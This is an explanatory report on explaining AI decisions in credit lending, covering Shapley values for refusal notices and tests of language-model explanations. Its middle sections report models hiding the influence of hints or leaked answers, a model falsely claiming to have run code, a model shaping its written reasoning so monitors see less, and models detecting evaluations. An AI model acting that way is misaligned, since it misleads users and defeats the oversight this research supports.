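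*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts earned money for good predictions and could delegate any case to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. These results suggest explaining a model's overall logic to staff during training, before they see individual cases.

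In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more years of machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the flawed model. But the survey's tutorial left most readers confused, so a short course is unlikely to be enough. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each of 20 decisions whether they had been right, but explanations still did not improve their accuracy.

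Changes to the procedure have more direct support. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people write down their own estimate of a flat's price before seeing the model, those who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting its errors than those with the black box. In another experiment, with 800 people, a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of rooms essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. A lender could apply both methods by having loan officers record a provisional decision before they see the score and by flagging applications unlike those in the training data.

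The same explanation design may not suit everyone. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do. A lender that redesigns its review screen therefore has to test it on its own loan officers and check individual results as well as the average.

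## Tests of explanations for large language models

A loan officer may also work from text that a large language model wrote, such as an application summary that ends by recommending refusal. Developers built toolkits like SHAP mainly for models that take a fixed list of named features and produce a single score. A language model instead takes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. A 300-word answer requires several hundred predictions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

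Single tokens also make poor features. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but means little on its own, and it has no obvious neutral replacement. Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute, because a prompt of 2,000 tokens has about $10^{602}$ possible subsets of tokens.

The same input can also produce different answers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain that a language model computes probabilities for the next token and that a random draw then picks one of the likely candidates. If an assistant recommends refusing the same application in seven of ten runs, an explanation of one refusal does not explain why the other three runs recommended approval.

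Limited access to the model is often the main constraint on testing. Few financial firms can afford to build their own language model, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that suppliers may be reluctant to explain how theirs work or how they trained them. In a UK survey they cite, half the respondents only partly understood the AI they use because it came from third parties. A customer may receive only the text of the answer, and some suppliers show only a summary of the model's reasoning. To study the model's internal activity, a validator needs either the supplier's cooperation or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which removes this obstacle.

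Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite Singapore's financial regulator, which sees a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI. SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, and the OCC's framework for examiners does not require a particular form of explanation, so a US bank has to set its own standard.

### Attribution to words and documents

Someone with access to the weights can apply Integrated Gradients to a language model. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the method computes an attribution for every number and adds up the attributions for each token. The result explains one chosen output, such as the probability that the next word is "refuse", and is hard to turn into an explanation of a whole paragraph. Rankings of single words also require caution, since Krishna and colleagues found that methods rarely agree on them.

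Whole documents are easier to handle. Many business assistants search a company's files and add the relevant passages to the prompt, and anyone who controls the prompt can remove a passage and run the model again. Suppose a bank's assistant retrieves a policy manual, a memo that repeats the same rule and an irrelevant product sheet. These invented figures show how often it answers that the policy allows no exception:

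| Documents in the prompt | Share of runs with that answer |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Without the manual | 0.88 |
| Without the memo | 0.88 |
| Without the manual and the memo | 0.30 |

Removing one document at a time makes the manual and the memo look unimportant, because each can substitute for the other. If the product sheet never makes a difference, the manual and the memo each have a Shapley value of 0.30. Calculating Shapley values for three documents requires eight versions of the prompt. If the supplier does not return probabilities, the validator also has to estimate them from repeated runs. With 100 runs per version, the typical error in an estimated probability of 0.90 is 0.03, which is larger than the effect of removing one document.

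Assistants also often cite their sources, but the model generates those citations as part of its text, so they do not measure what influenced the answer. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how readily a model cites evidence unrelated to the case. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, wrote 600 reports, one for each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies under each of ten conditions. In one condition, it received readings of another language model's internal activity as that model processed the passage. In a control condition, the readings came from a different passage.

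The reports cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence when the model had the right readings and 9.7 when it had mismatched ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports with mismatched readings at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The model could still read the passage itself, so it often reached a sound conclusion and attached irrelevant citations.

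A larger model might do better, but the control is worth copying. A validator can swap in documents from another case and count how often the assistant cites them. In ordinary use, citations are useful because a reader can open the source and check whether it supports the statement. This check can show that the answer is correct, but not how the model arrived at it.

### The model's own reasoning

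Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. It looks like the ideal explanation because it is in plain language and takes no extra work to produce. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

In the standard test, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

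In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran this test with six kinds of hint. When hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) summarises these results and extends the main test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions.

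The models Young tested acknowledged the hint more often, in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double its rate in the earlier study. To explain this difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the supplier may have updated the model and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently.

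The table shows how much the results depend on the judging method. The stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The looser method accepted any reasoning that matched certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Stricter judge | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation" the model chose this answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
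| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone gained unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate under one method and the highest under the other. Models often mentioned the professor and then wrote as if they had reached the answer independently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, recommends using at least two methods and reporting the range. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "83% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier states the exact criterion.

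The acknowledgement rate also doesn't show how often the model follows hints. In Young's test, a written hint changed the answer in about 34% of runs, and in about 10% of runs it did so without the model acknowledging it. A model that rarely follows irrelevant hints could be safer than one that often follows them and usually acknowledges them.

Models mention hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found almost no cases where the answer mentions a hint that the reasoning leaves out. An organisation that files only the final answer loses most of these acknowledgements, but it may have no choice if the supplier hides the reasoning.

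### Influences that arrive through emails and tools

Business assistants read emails, customer records and the output of other software as well as the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of an influence matters. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompts included information about the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some prompts stated the user's preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

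Gema and colleagues looked for reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. They also measured silent adoption, the share of all cases in which the answer followed the preference and the reasoning recorded no such decision:

$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{share that follow} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record it})$$

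If a model follows the preference in half of all cases and records this in 60% of them, silent adoption is 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages. Written reasoning is least informative in cases like an assistant reading a relationship manager's enthusiastic email about an applicant.

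Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning had little effect. The main findings held with a second judge, but every model's rate of recorded decisions was higher, so the direction of the gaps is more certain than the exact rates.

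The reasoning also added little for an automated reviewer. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score how far each answer was tailored to the user. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Including the reasoning improved the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 for preferences in user messages, and by no detectable amount for preferences from tools. A weaker reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the reasoning, and did so in all conditions.

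Commercial models have similar gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models on 1 September, describes coding tasks where someone had left the solution in the project files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. The sample was too small to clearly distinguish this rate from those of several other Claude models. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually able to control what its written reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

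Anthropic had a more favourable finding for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose written reasoning it described as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Both findings can be right, because reasoning may be a good guide to what a model will do next, which is useful for stopping a harmful action, and still omit where an answer came from. A compliance file that uses reasoning as a record of causes needs the reasoning to show accurately where the answer came from.

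Hint tests are cheap and need no access to a model's internals. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 cases. A lender could add a fact that its assistant is forbidden to consider, such as an applicant's religion, to the notes the assistant reads, then count how often the recommendation changes and check whether the reasoning mentions that fact. Passing would show only that the model discloses that kind of influence when it comes from the notes.

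### Probes and readings of internal activity

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. These activations may contain a trace of an influence that the model's written reasoning omits.

The simplest way to look is a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the activations. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes one for detecting reasoning that merely justifies an answer the model already had:

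1. Collect examples of both kinds. For genuine reasoning, the researchers asked a model to solve a problem step by step. For the other kind, they gave it the answer and asked for a convincing derivation.
2. Remove the instructions, so that the probe cannot recognise them, and run the question and the reasoning through the model.
3. Record the activations at the last token, compress them to 50 numbers and fit a logistic regression that separates the two kinds.
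4. Test the probe on examples it has not seen, and compare its accuracy with that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

In a second set of examples, planted hints changed the model's answer from wrong to right but did not appear in its reasoning. This set guards against a probe that has learned only to recognize reasoning written on instruction. Even if a probe passes, it shows that information is present in the activations but does not prove that the model used it.

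Unlike a probe, which finds only what its builder looks for, a sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties. It rewrites the activations as a combination of many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers or other models then label each pattern by the text that triggers it. Researchers call these patterns "features", although they are not inputs. Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026).

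Natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences. One model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They report that on an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed those with other tools. They also released trained versions for popular open-weight models, so validators of those models don't need to train their own.

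*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, points out that the decoded sentences can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. In some examples, Anthropic edited the decoded text and the model's output changed accordingly. This is good evidence that those readings captured something the model used, but it isn't evidence about untested readings.

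### Internal readings as audit evidence

Yoo's experiment tested whether internal readings from sparse autoencoders and other tools improve a report. It mainly compared reports based on these readings, reports based on notes and quotations from the policy passage, and reports based on both. Reviewers wrote briefs before seeing the reports, then checked the reports against those briefs.

| Average score, 1 to 5 | Notes on the passage | Internal readings | Both |
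|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Support from the passage | 4.52 | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| Usefulness | 4.68 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.13 |

Internal readings alone made the reports worse on every measure. Adding them to the notes made the reports slightly more useful, although misuse of evidence rose in all 60 cases. The combined package contained about seven times as many items as the notes alone, which may explain the gain.

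The model that wrote the reports cited 93% of the available sparse-autoencoder entries, and 96% when the entries came from the wrong passage, apparently because their labels were readable. An auditor who finds a label such as "deception" in a file therefore has to ask who checked that it applied to the case. These results concern reports on policy texts, and readings of a model's internals may be more valuable when the model itself is under investigation.

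### What developers have put in system cards

At least one developer cites methods for examining a model's internals in its public safety documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has a section on them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found patterns with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". It used gradients to estimate which patterns affected the output. The contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, indicate that the November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on such methods.

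For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder and had it review transcripts that monitoring had flagged. The investigator looked for places where the autoencoder's readings of the model's internal state differed from what the model had written, and people reviewed the groups of findings. In one case, the model had rewritten a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no means of running code. The readings at those words described an invented experiment.

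Anthropic concluded that none of the findings pointed to significant misalignment. The review is useful for finding problems that other tests missed, but it can't show how common they are, because the transcripts were not a random sample. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model. An auditor would have to note this difference if they applied the sample compliance record's rule that evidence must match the version in use.

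A business customer can't repeat such a review on a closed model. It can cite the system card as the supplier's evidence about the model in general, but the card does not cover the customer's own prompts, documents and decisions.

### Tracing a computation

An attribution graph is meant to show the steps a model takes between input and output. Researchers represent the model's activity as labelled patterns, estimate how strongly each pattern drives later ones, and draw the strongest links from the prompt to the chosen token. They then suppress a pattern and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. A person still has to interpret the graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces its newer method, acknowledges that tools such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Each graph also describes only one output for one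 prompt.

Activation patching is a simpler way to test whether one part of a model matters. Researchers run the model on a normal question and on an altered version that pushes it towards the wrong answer. They then copy the activations at one point from the normal run into the altered one and see how much of the right answer returns. The usual measure is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

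where $m$ is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong one. If $m$ is 3 in the normal run, −2 in the altered run and −1 after patching, recovery is 0.2, or 20%.

Yoo applied patching to Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, on questions about how binding a rule was. Copying the activations at the last token recovered about 20% of the difference at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8, both above the 9% threshold for a meaningful effect. The 95% interval at layer 7 was wide, from 3% to 40%. No layer exceeded the threshold when the prompt was reworded, or when the original prompt was used for questions about which body held authority.

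So most of the effect remained unexplained, even for a short, forced-choice question in a model far smaller than commercial ones. Patching can support a narrow claim, such as that a certain layer affects the answer to a certain prompt. These methods could not yet satisfy a policy that required a full account of how a language model reaches its recommendations.

### Evidence for a generative system

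Removing documents is the most practical explanation method for supporting a claim that an organisation knows what drives its system's answers. A bank can do this for a few hundred typical questions and report which sources change the answers most. If the bank has the model's weights, token attributions, probes and graphs can suggest what else to test. The bank should keep a log of each prompt, retrieved document, tool output, answer and model version, because nobody can repeat a test without knowing what the model received.

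Reasons given to customers must meet a higher standard, and a model's written reasoning doesn't meet it. If an assistant's stated reason for recommending refusal is late payments, the lender can remove them from the application and rerun it many times. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason is doubtful. A more dependable design uses a separate credit model to make the decision and the language model only to draft the letter. The lender can then test the reasons with the methods used for ordinary credit models and check that the letter repeats them correctly.

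To show that a forbidden characteristic does not affect a model's recommendations, a lender can send pairs of applications that differ only in details that suggest the characteristic, such as the applicant's name. Because answers can vary even for identical applications, the lender also has to run identical pairs to measure how often the recommendation changes by chance. If none of 1,000 altered pairs leads to a change, the true rate is probably below 0.3% for applications like those tested. Other details that suggest the characteristic may still affect recommendations, so the lender also has to compare actual outcomes between groups. Written reasoning that does not mention the characteristic is very weak evidence that it had no effect, because models often leave out factors that influenced their answers.

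Behavioural tests can also be unreliable, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that readings of Claude's internal state showed it detecting an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. A bank can reduce the problem by building its tests from logged cases in their original format.

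The bank reruns the same test cases on a schedule, and whenever the supplier changes the model, to check whether the model's behaviour has shifted since approval. With 500 questions, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 88% is only just statistically significant if the errors in the two runs are independent, so detecting smaller changes requires more cases.

For agents, which act as well as write text, logs are better evidence than any explanation from the model. A log shows whether a simulation ran, which files the agent opened and whether a person approved a payment. It does not show why the agent acted, but many internal rules concern only what it did. An organization that bars agents from sending money without approval needs a control that blocks unapproved payments and a record that the control worked.

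## How a lender uses Shapley values in refusal notices and model validation

Banks seldom use generative AI to decide on credit because they doubt they can manage the risks, according to FinRegLab's April 2026 framework for machine-learning credit models. They mostly use models that are trained once on past loans and stay fixed until developers update them. With such a model, a lender can use Shapley values to find the reasons to give in a refusal notice and to check what the model has learned.

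The framework grew out of discussions in a working group convened by the OCC, and it names four participating banks: Citibank, Fifth Third Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony. It reports participants' unaudited descriptions of their own practice and uses phrases such as "many lenders" without giving numbers. The OCC does not endorse it, and the banks do not necessarily endorse every technique in it. Its references to bank guidance went out of date within days because they cite SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies replaced with SR 26-2 on 17 April.

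### Choosing the method and the reference group

The lender first chooses an explanation method that suits the model, such as interventional Tree SHAP for XGBoost. Some companies used to take the reasons in their refusal notices from a linear surrogate model, but FinRegLab reports wide agreement that surrogates are too inaccurate for this purpose.

The lender next chooses a reference group. Many lenders use approved applicants, but some use the highest score the model can give and list the features on which the applicant fell furthest below that maximum. This benchmark stays the same when the lender moves its cut-off, for instance in a recession. But it compares the applicant with a perfect borrower, so the notice may name a weakness that most approved applicants share.

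"Approved applicants" can mean different groups, and the choice of group can change which factor contributes most to a refused applicant's gap in score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and examined a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of people who had only just passed. When the applicant was compared with people who had passed despite more similar delinquency histories, and who were using an average of 27% of their revolving credit, revolving credit contributed most.

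Both results are correct. The broad comparison explains why the applicant scored worse than a typical borrower just above the cut-off, and the narrow one explains what separated the applicant from others who had fallen behind but still passed. A policy that requires only "a comparison with approved applicants" lets the developer choose either one, and therefore choose the leading reason.

The mathematics of Shapley values can't settle this choice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reach a similar conclusion about a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting refusal reasons by their average Shapley contribution. They find that the form of the notice, the disclosure rules and the purposes of disclosure support some of the bank's choices, but that others remain open whatever the method's mathematical properties.

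### From eight features to four reasons

A model may have hundreds of features, many of them variations on the same fact, so the lender maps each feature to a reason that can appear on the notice. Several features can share a reason, but a feature rarely has more than one.

FinRegLab gives the example of a refused applicant compared with approved borrowers. These eight features contributed most to the gap in scores:

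| Feature | Applicant's value | Shapley value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquencies on bank cards, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Card delinquencies |
| Delinquencies on store cards, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Card delinquencies |
| Delinquencies on bank cards, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Card delinquencies |
| Delinquencies on store cards, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Card delinquencies |
| Credit utilisation today | 101% | 0.10 | Credit utilisation |
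| Average credit utilisation, last 6 months | 99% | 0.10 | Credit utilisation |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 1 | 0.10 | Bankruptcy |

When the lender adds up the values under each reason, card delinquencies get 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.70, credit utilisation gets 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and unsecured balances and bankruptcy get 0.10 each. All four reasons fit on the notice. If the lender instead listed the four features with the largest values, card delinquencies would fill all four places and the applicant would learn nothing about the other problems.

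The lender can add these values because each is a share of the same gap, measured in the same units. The sum is the part of the gap credited to that group of features. The lender can't add LIME's coefficients in this way.

The totals can still depend on how many features the developer made from one fact, as the example with separate bank-card and store-card features showed. This matters most when two reasons have similar totals, as unsecured balances and bankruptcy do here.

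### Deciding what belongs together

Lenders often start grouping features by looking at how the developers built them. If a model uses a customer's average, highest and lowest card balance, all three can go under "high credit card balances". Some lenders also look for correlated features, but FinRegLab stresses that correlation alone does not justify a group.

The right level of detail depends on what the applicant needs the notice for. A reason such as "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps someone who has never missed a mortgage payment to spot an error in their credit report. But another applicant might read it as advice to pay the mortgage first and fall behind on other loans, even though serious delinquencies on those loans would lower the score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

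If a refusal notice gives only the name of a feature that combines several facts, the applicant can't tell which record to check. A debt-to-income ratio, for example, may draw on credit-bureau records for the debt and on tax records or bank statements for the income. Some lenders avoid building such features, and others state whether the debt or the income was the main problem.

### What a group can hide

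FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting Policy Analysis* (2023) illustrates the case for grouping related reasons with an analogy. Three lenders explain the same decision by the same model with slightly different settings, and their lists of reasons put crimson, cherry and ruby in different orders. A fourth lender groups these as red, which leaves room on the notice for blue and green. The fourth lender's applicant gets a more consistent explanation that covers more of what the model did.

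The same grouping discards detail, and a model with 1,500 features loses far more of it than a model with 15. FinRegLab warns that complex models may also give lenders more opportunities to conceal information that could attract scrutiny. For example, some lenders have used applicants' education to forecast their income. If the notice lists "insufficient income" as the reason, the applicant cannot tell that education lowered the score. In 2023 the CFPB indicated that such wording was probably not specific enough, but it has since revoked that guidance.

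Adding up the Shapley values of related features can also leave a serious problem out of the notice. Suppose a lender groups several features under one reason, "payment history". An applicant's recent missed payments contribute 0.30 to the gap, and a long clean record on older accounts contributes −0.25. The total is 0.05, so the notice may omit payment history even though the missed payments hurt the applicant more than any reason it lists. A lender can catch such cases by searching for features with large adverse values whose group is not in the notice.

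No grouping can show that two reasons mattered only in combination. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a balance of $200,000 than on one of $50,000. A notice that lists late payments and the mortgage balance separately does not convey this.

### Refusals that involve more than one rule or model

Many lenders combine a model with fixed rules, such as refusing anyone who has been bankrupt in the past two years. If a rule caused an automatic refusal, the notice must include that rule. In the example above, bankruptcy has one of the smallest contributions, but under such a rule the notice would have to include it even if its Shapley value were zero. The software that writes the notices therefore needs the result of every rule as well as the model's score.

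Some banks also use a "second look" model, which reassesses only applicants the main model has refused. According to FinRegLab, many lenders leave the second model out of the notice, reasoning that it can only help the applicant. Others take the reasons from the second model because a better result there would have led to approval. Combining reasons from both models is so complicated that lenders rarely try. A policy should specify which model the notice explains, because tests of one model's reasons are not evidence about the other's.

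### Checking the reasons against the model

FinRegLab describes a check that adapts the perturbation test from the 2023 experiment to grouped reasons:

1. Take a refused applicant and one of the reasons on the notice.
2. Pick a random applicant from among those with the best scores.
3. Replace the refused applicant's values for every feature under that reason with the good applicant's values, and leave the rest alone.
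4. Rescore the altered application. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop in rank.
5. Repeat with other good applicants and record the average change with a confidence interval.

The lender does this for each reason and for a large enough sample of refused applicants. In the example, the good applicant has no card delinquencies:

| Reason | Before the substitution | After the substitution |
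|---|---|---|
| Card delinquencies | 0.70 | 0 |
| Credit utilisation | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Unsecured balances | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.46 |

The predicted risk falls and the notice no longer lists card delinquencies, so this round supports the stated reason. The total drops by 0.64 rather than 0.70 because the contributions of the other features rise slightly. Such a mismatch does not indicate an error, because a Shapley value does not measure the effect of removing a feature.

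Replacing all four delinquency features together also avoids creating some impossible applicants. If the lender set only the 90-day counts to zero, the altered applicant would have three delinquencies in the last 30 days and none in the last 90.

The check can still create unrealistic records when related features belong to different refusal reasons. If the lender replaces this applicant's credit utilisation with 10% but leaves the $124,058 of unsecured debt, the result resembles few real borrowers, so the model's prediction for it is less reliable. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block to avoid this problem.

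### What the check does not prove

The drop in rank is weak evidence because it is almost automatic. Once the applicant's values for those features are close to the reference group's, interventional SHAP gives the features a contribution near zero, however important they are to the model. The fall in predicted risk is better evidence because it comes from the model itself.

A clear fall in predicted risk shows that the reason counted against the applicant, but not that it was among the most important. In a sensible model, replacing almost any weakness with a top applicant's values should lower the risk. FinRegLab therefore suggests running the same substitution on reasons left off the notice, which should produce smaller improvements on average.

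That comparison can catch errors caused by adding up Shapley values. In the example with late payments split between bank cards and store cards, high card use has the larger total, 0.183 compared with 0.167 for late payments. But replacing both late-payment features lowers the risk by 0.30, while replacing card use lowers it by 0.25. A lender that gave only one reason based on the totals would have cited card use, even though it has the smaller effect.

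A group of features can also pass when only one of them affects the score. Replacing all four delinquency features, for example, would lower the risk even if three of them were irrelevant. The validator would find this by also replacing the features one at a time, although features that duplicate each other may then all seem unimportant.

The check also does not show that a reason affected the decision. In the two-feature example with a threshold of 0.12, high card use would pass the check even though it could not change the outcome. FinRegLab acknowledges that the method does not provide perfect ground truth, because risk can be spread across related features that the lender has not grouped.

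Other reasonable tests can give the opposite result. Shanklin and colleagues compare several, including "comprehensiveness", which measures how far the model's score falls without the named features, and "sufficiency", which measures how much of the score those features produce alone. They prove that these two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

In the split late-payment example, an explanation that names only late payments on bank cards fails on comprehensiveness, because removing that feature leaves the risk at 0.40 while the store-card feature remains. An explanation that names only high card use does better, since removing it lowers the risk to 0.15. The bank-card explanation does better on sufficiency, because late payments on bank cards alone produce a risk of 0.15, closer to the applicant's 0.40 than the 0.10 that high card use alone produces.

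When the lender groups the two late-payment features, late payments score better on both tests. Grouping will not always remove the conflict between the tests, so a policy that requires "accurate" reasons should specify the test and the pass mark before the developer sees any results.

### Reviewing what the model has learned

Validators use Shapley values to examine the whole model as well as single refusals. According to FinRegLab's 2023 analysis, they can add up the contributions by source to see whether the model relies mainly on credit-bureau data, the bank's own records or information from applicants. They can also check whether it gives more weight to good or bad repayment behaviour, and repeat the analysis for different groups of customers. If most of the contributions come from one source, errors or gaps in that source could have a larger effect on the model's predictions.

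Model validation usually needs a different reference group from refusal notices. FinRegLab describes using a broad selection of applicants to assess a model's soundness and approved applicants to explain refusals. A validator who reuses the Shapley values from the notices would learn what separates refused applicants from approved ones, which is only part of how the model behaves.

Effect plots then show whether predicted risk moves in a sensible direction as each feature rises. When many features are versions of the same fact, a plot of one shows only a fraction of the effect. Some practitioners therefore add up the Shapley values for all of these features and plot the total.

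The hardest cases are non-monotonic effects, where risk rises over part of a feature's range and falls over another part. In one of FinRegLab's examples, applicants with very little credit are risky because they have a short history, and those with a lot are risky because they may be overextended. This pattern makes sense, and a monotonicity constraint, which forces the effect to run in one direction, would make the model less accurate for one of the two groups. The constraint is easier to justify when a reviewer can find no explanation for why the effect changes direction.

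A non-monotonic effect also makes the notice harder to write. "Credit usage too high" would be false for someone whose score fell because they hardly used credit. US rules do not require the notice to state a direction, so the lender could write "level of credit usage", but the applicant would not know whether to use more credit or less. Some lenders use a second feature to capture the opposite trend, so that each direction has its own reason. They then have to test that each customer gets the right one.

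A large Shapley value does not show that a feature contains much information about default. Sudjianto and Burakov propose measuring that information separately, by comparing the chance of default given the full record with the chance given the record without that feature. Suppose an applicant's chance of default is 10% based on everything in the record except revolving credit, and 20% when revolving credit is included. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25.

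Once a lender knows an applicant's payment history and recent credit enquiries, card use may add little to this estimate, even if it accounts for a large share of the model's score. The refusal notice should still name card use, because the notice has to explain the score. But a validator checking whether the model's reliance on card use is justified needs evidence about defaults. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, where they could compute the true values, weak effects were hard to distinguish from estimation error, so the measure is most useful for a model's strongest features.

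### Simpler benchmarks and reproducible models

Some banks require developers to build a traditional model as a benchmark for the complex one. FinRegLab recommends making the comparison as fair as possible, for instance by testing both models on the same samples and checking that the benchmark's data are equally complete. If no similar model exists, some lenders use a general credit score instead. Banks differ on how much more accurate the complex model must be.

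Before replacing a model with a more complex one, some lenders examine the applicants whom one model would approve and the other refuse, and use explanation tools to find out why the two disagree. A validator may learn more from these cases than from a global ranking of features, because they show which people the more complex model would help or harm.

Validators also rebuild the model from its data to confirm that they get the same result. This is harder with machine learning because training often includes random steps. Models also depend on open-source packages that change often, and even a security update to the operating system can force other updates that shift the model's output. Banks increasingly use containers, which package a model with the exact software it needs. A lender can preserve the explanation tool the same way.

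After launch, some banks monitor how often each reason appears on their notices. A sudden rise in "limited credit history" might mean that a marketing campaign has attracted younger applicants, or that the model or the lender's policy has changed. When a model has thousands of features, staff can't review an alert for every shift, so some banks adapt their older checks on individual features to give more weight to those that contribute most to predictions.

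### Whether the explanation tool needs its own validation

FinRegLab reports that a few banks put their choice of explanation tool through model risk management. Many more test their tools without formally treating them as models, and some automatically check the tool's accuracy for each credit model.

Under the strictest version of this approach, which FinRegLab discussed in 2023, a bank would review, validate and monitor each use of a tool separately. SHAP used for refusal notices and SHAP used to assess conceptual soundness would count as two models. Supervisors would get consistent records, and banks could still design their own tests. The main objection is the cost, especially for small institutions with few specialists.

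SR 26-2 does not settle whether an explanation tool such as SHAP needs formal validation, and its wording slightly weakens the case for it. The older guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories". The new definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, drops "mathematical" and covers only complex methods. SHAP easily fitted the old definition, but whether it fits the new one is debatable. For tools outside the definition, the agencies leave the choice of controls to the bank's own governance, so the internal policy has to state whether an explanation tool needs validation.

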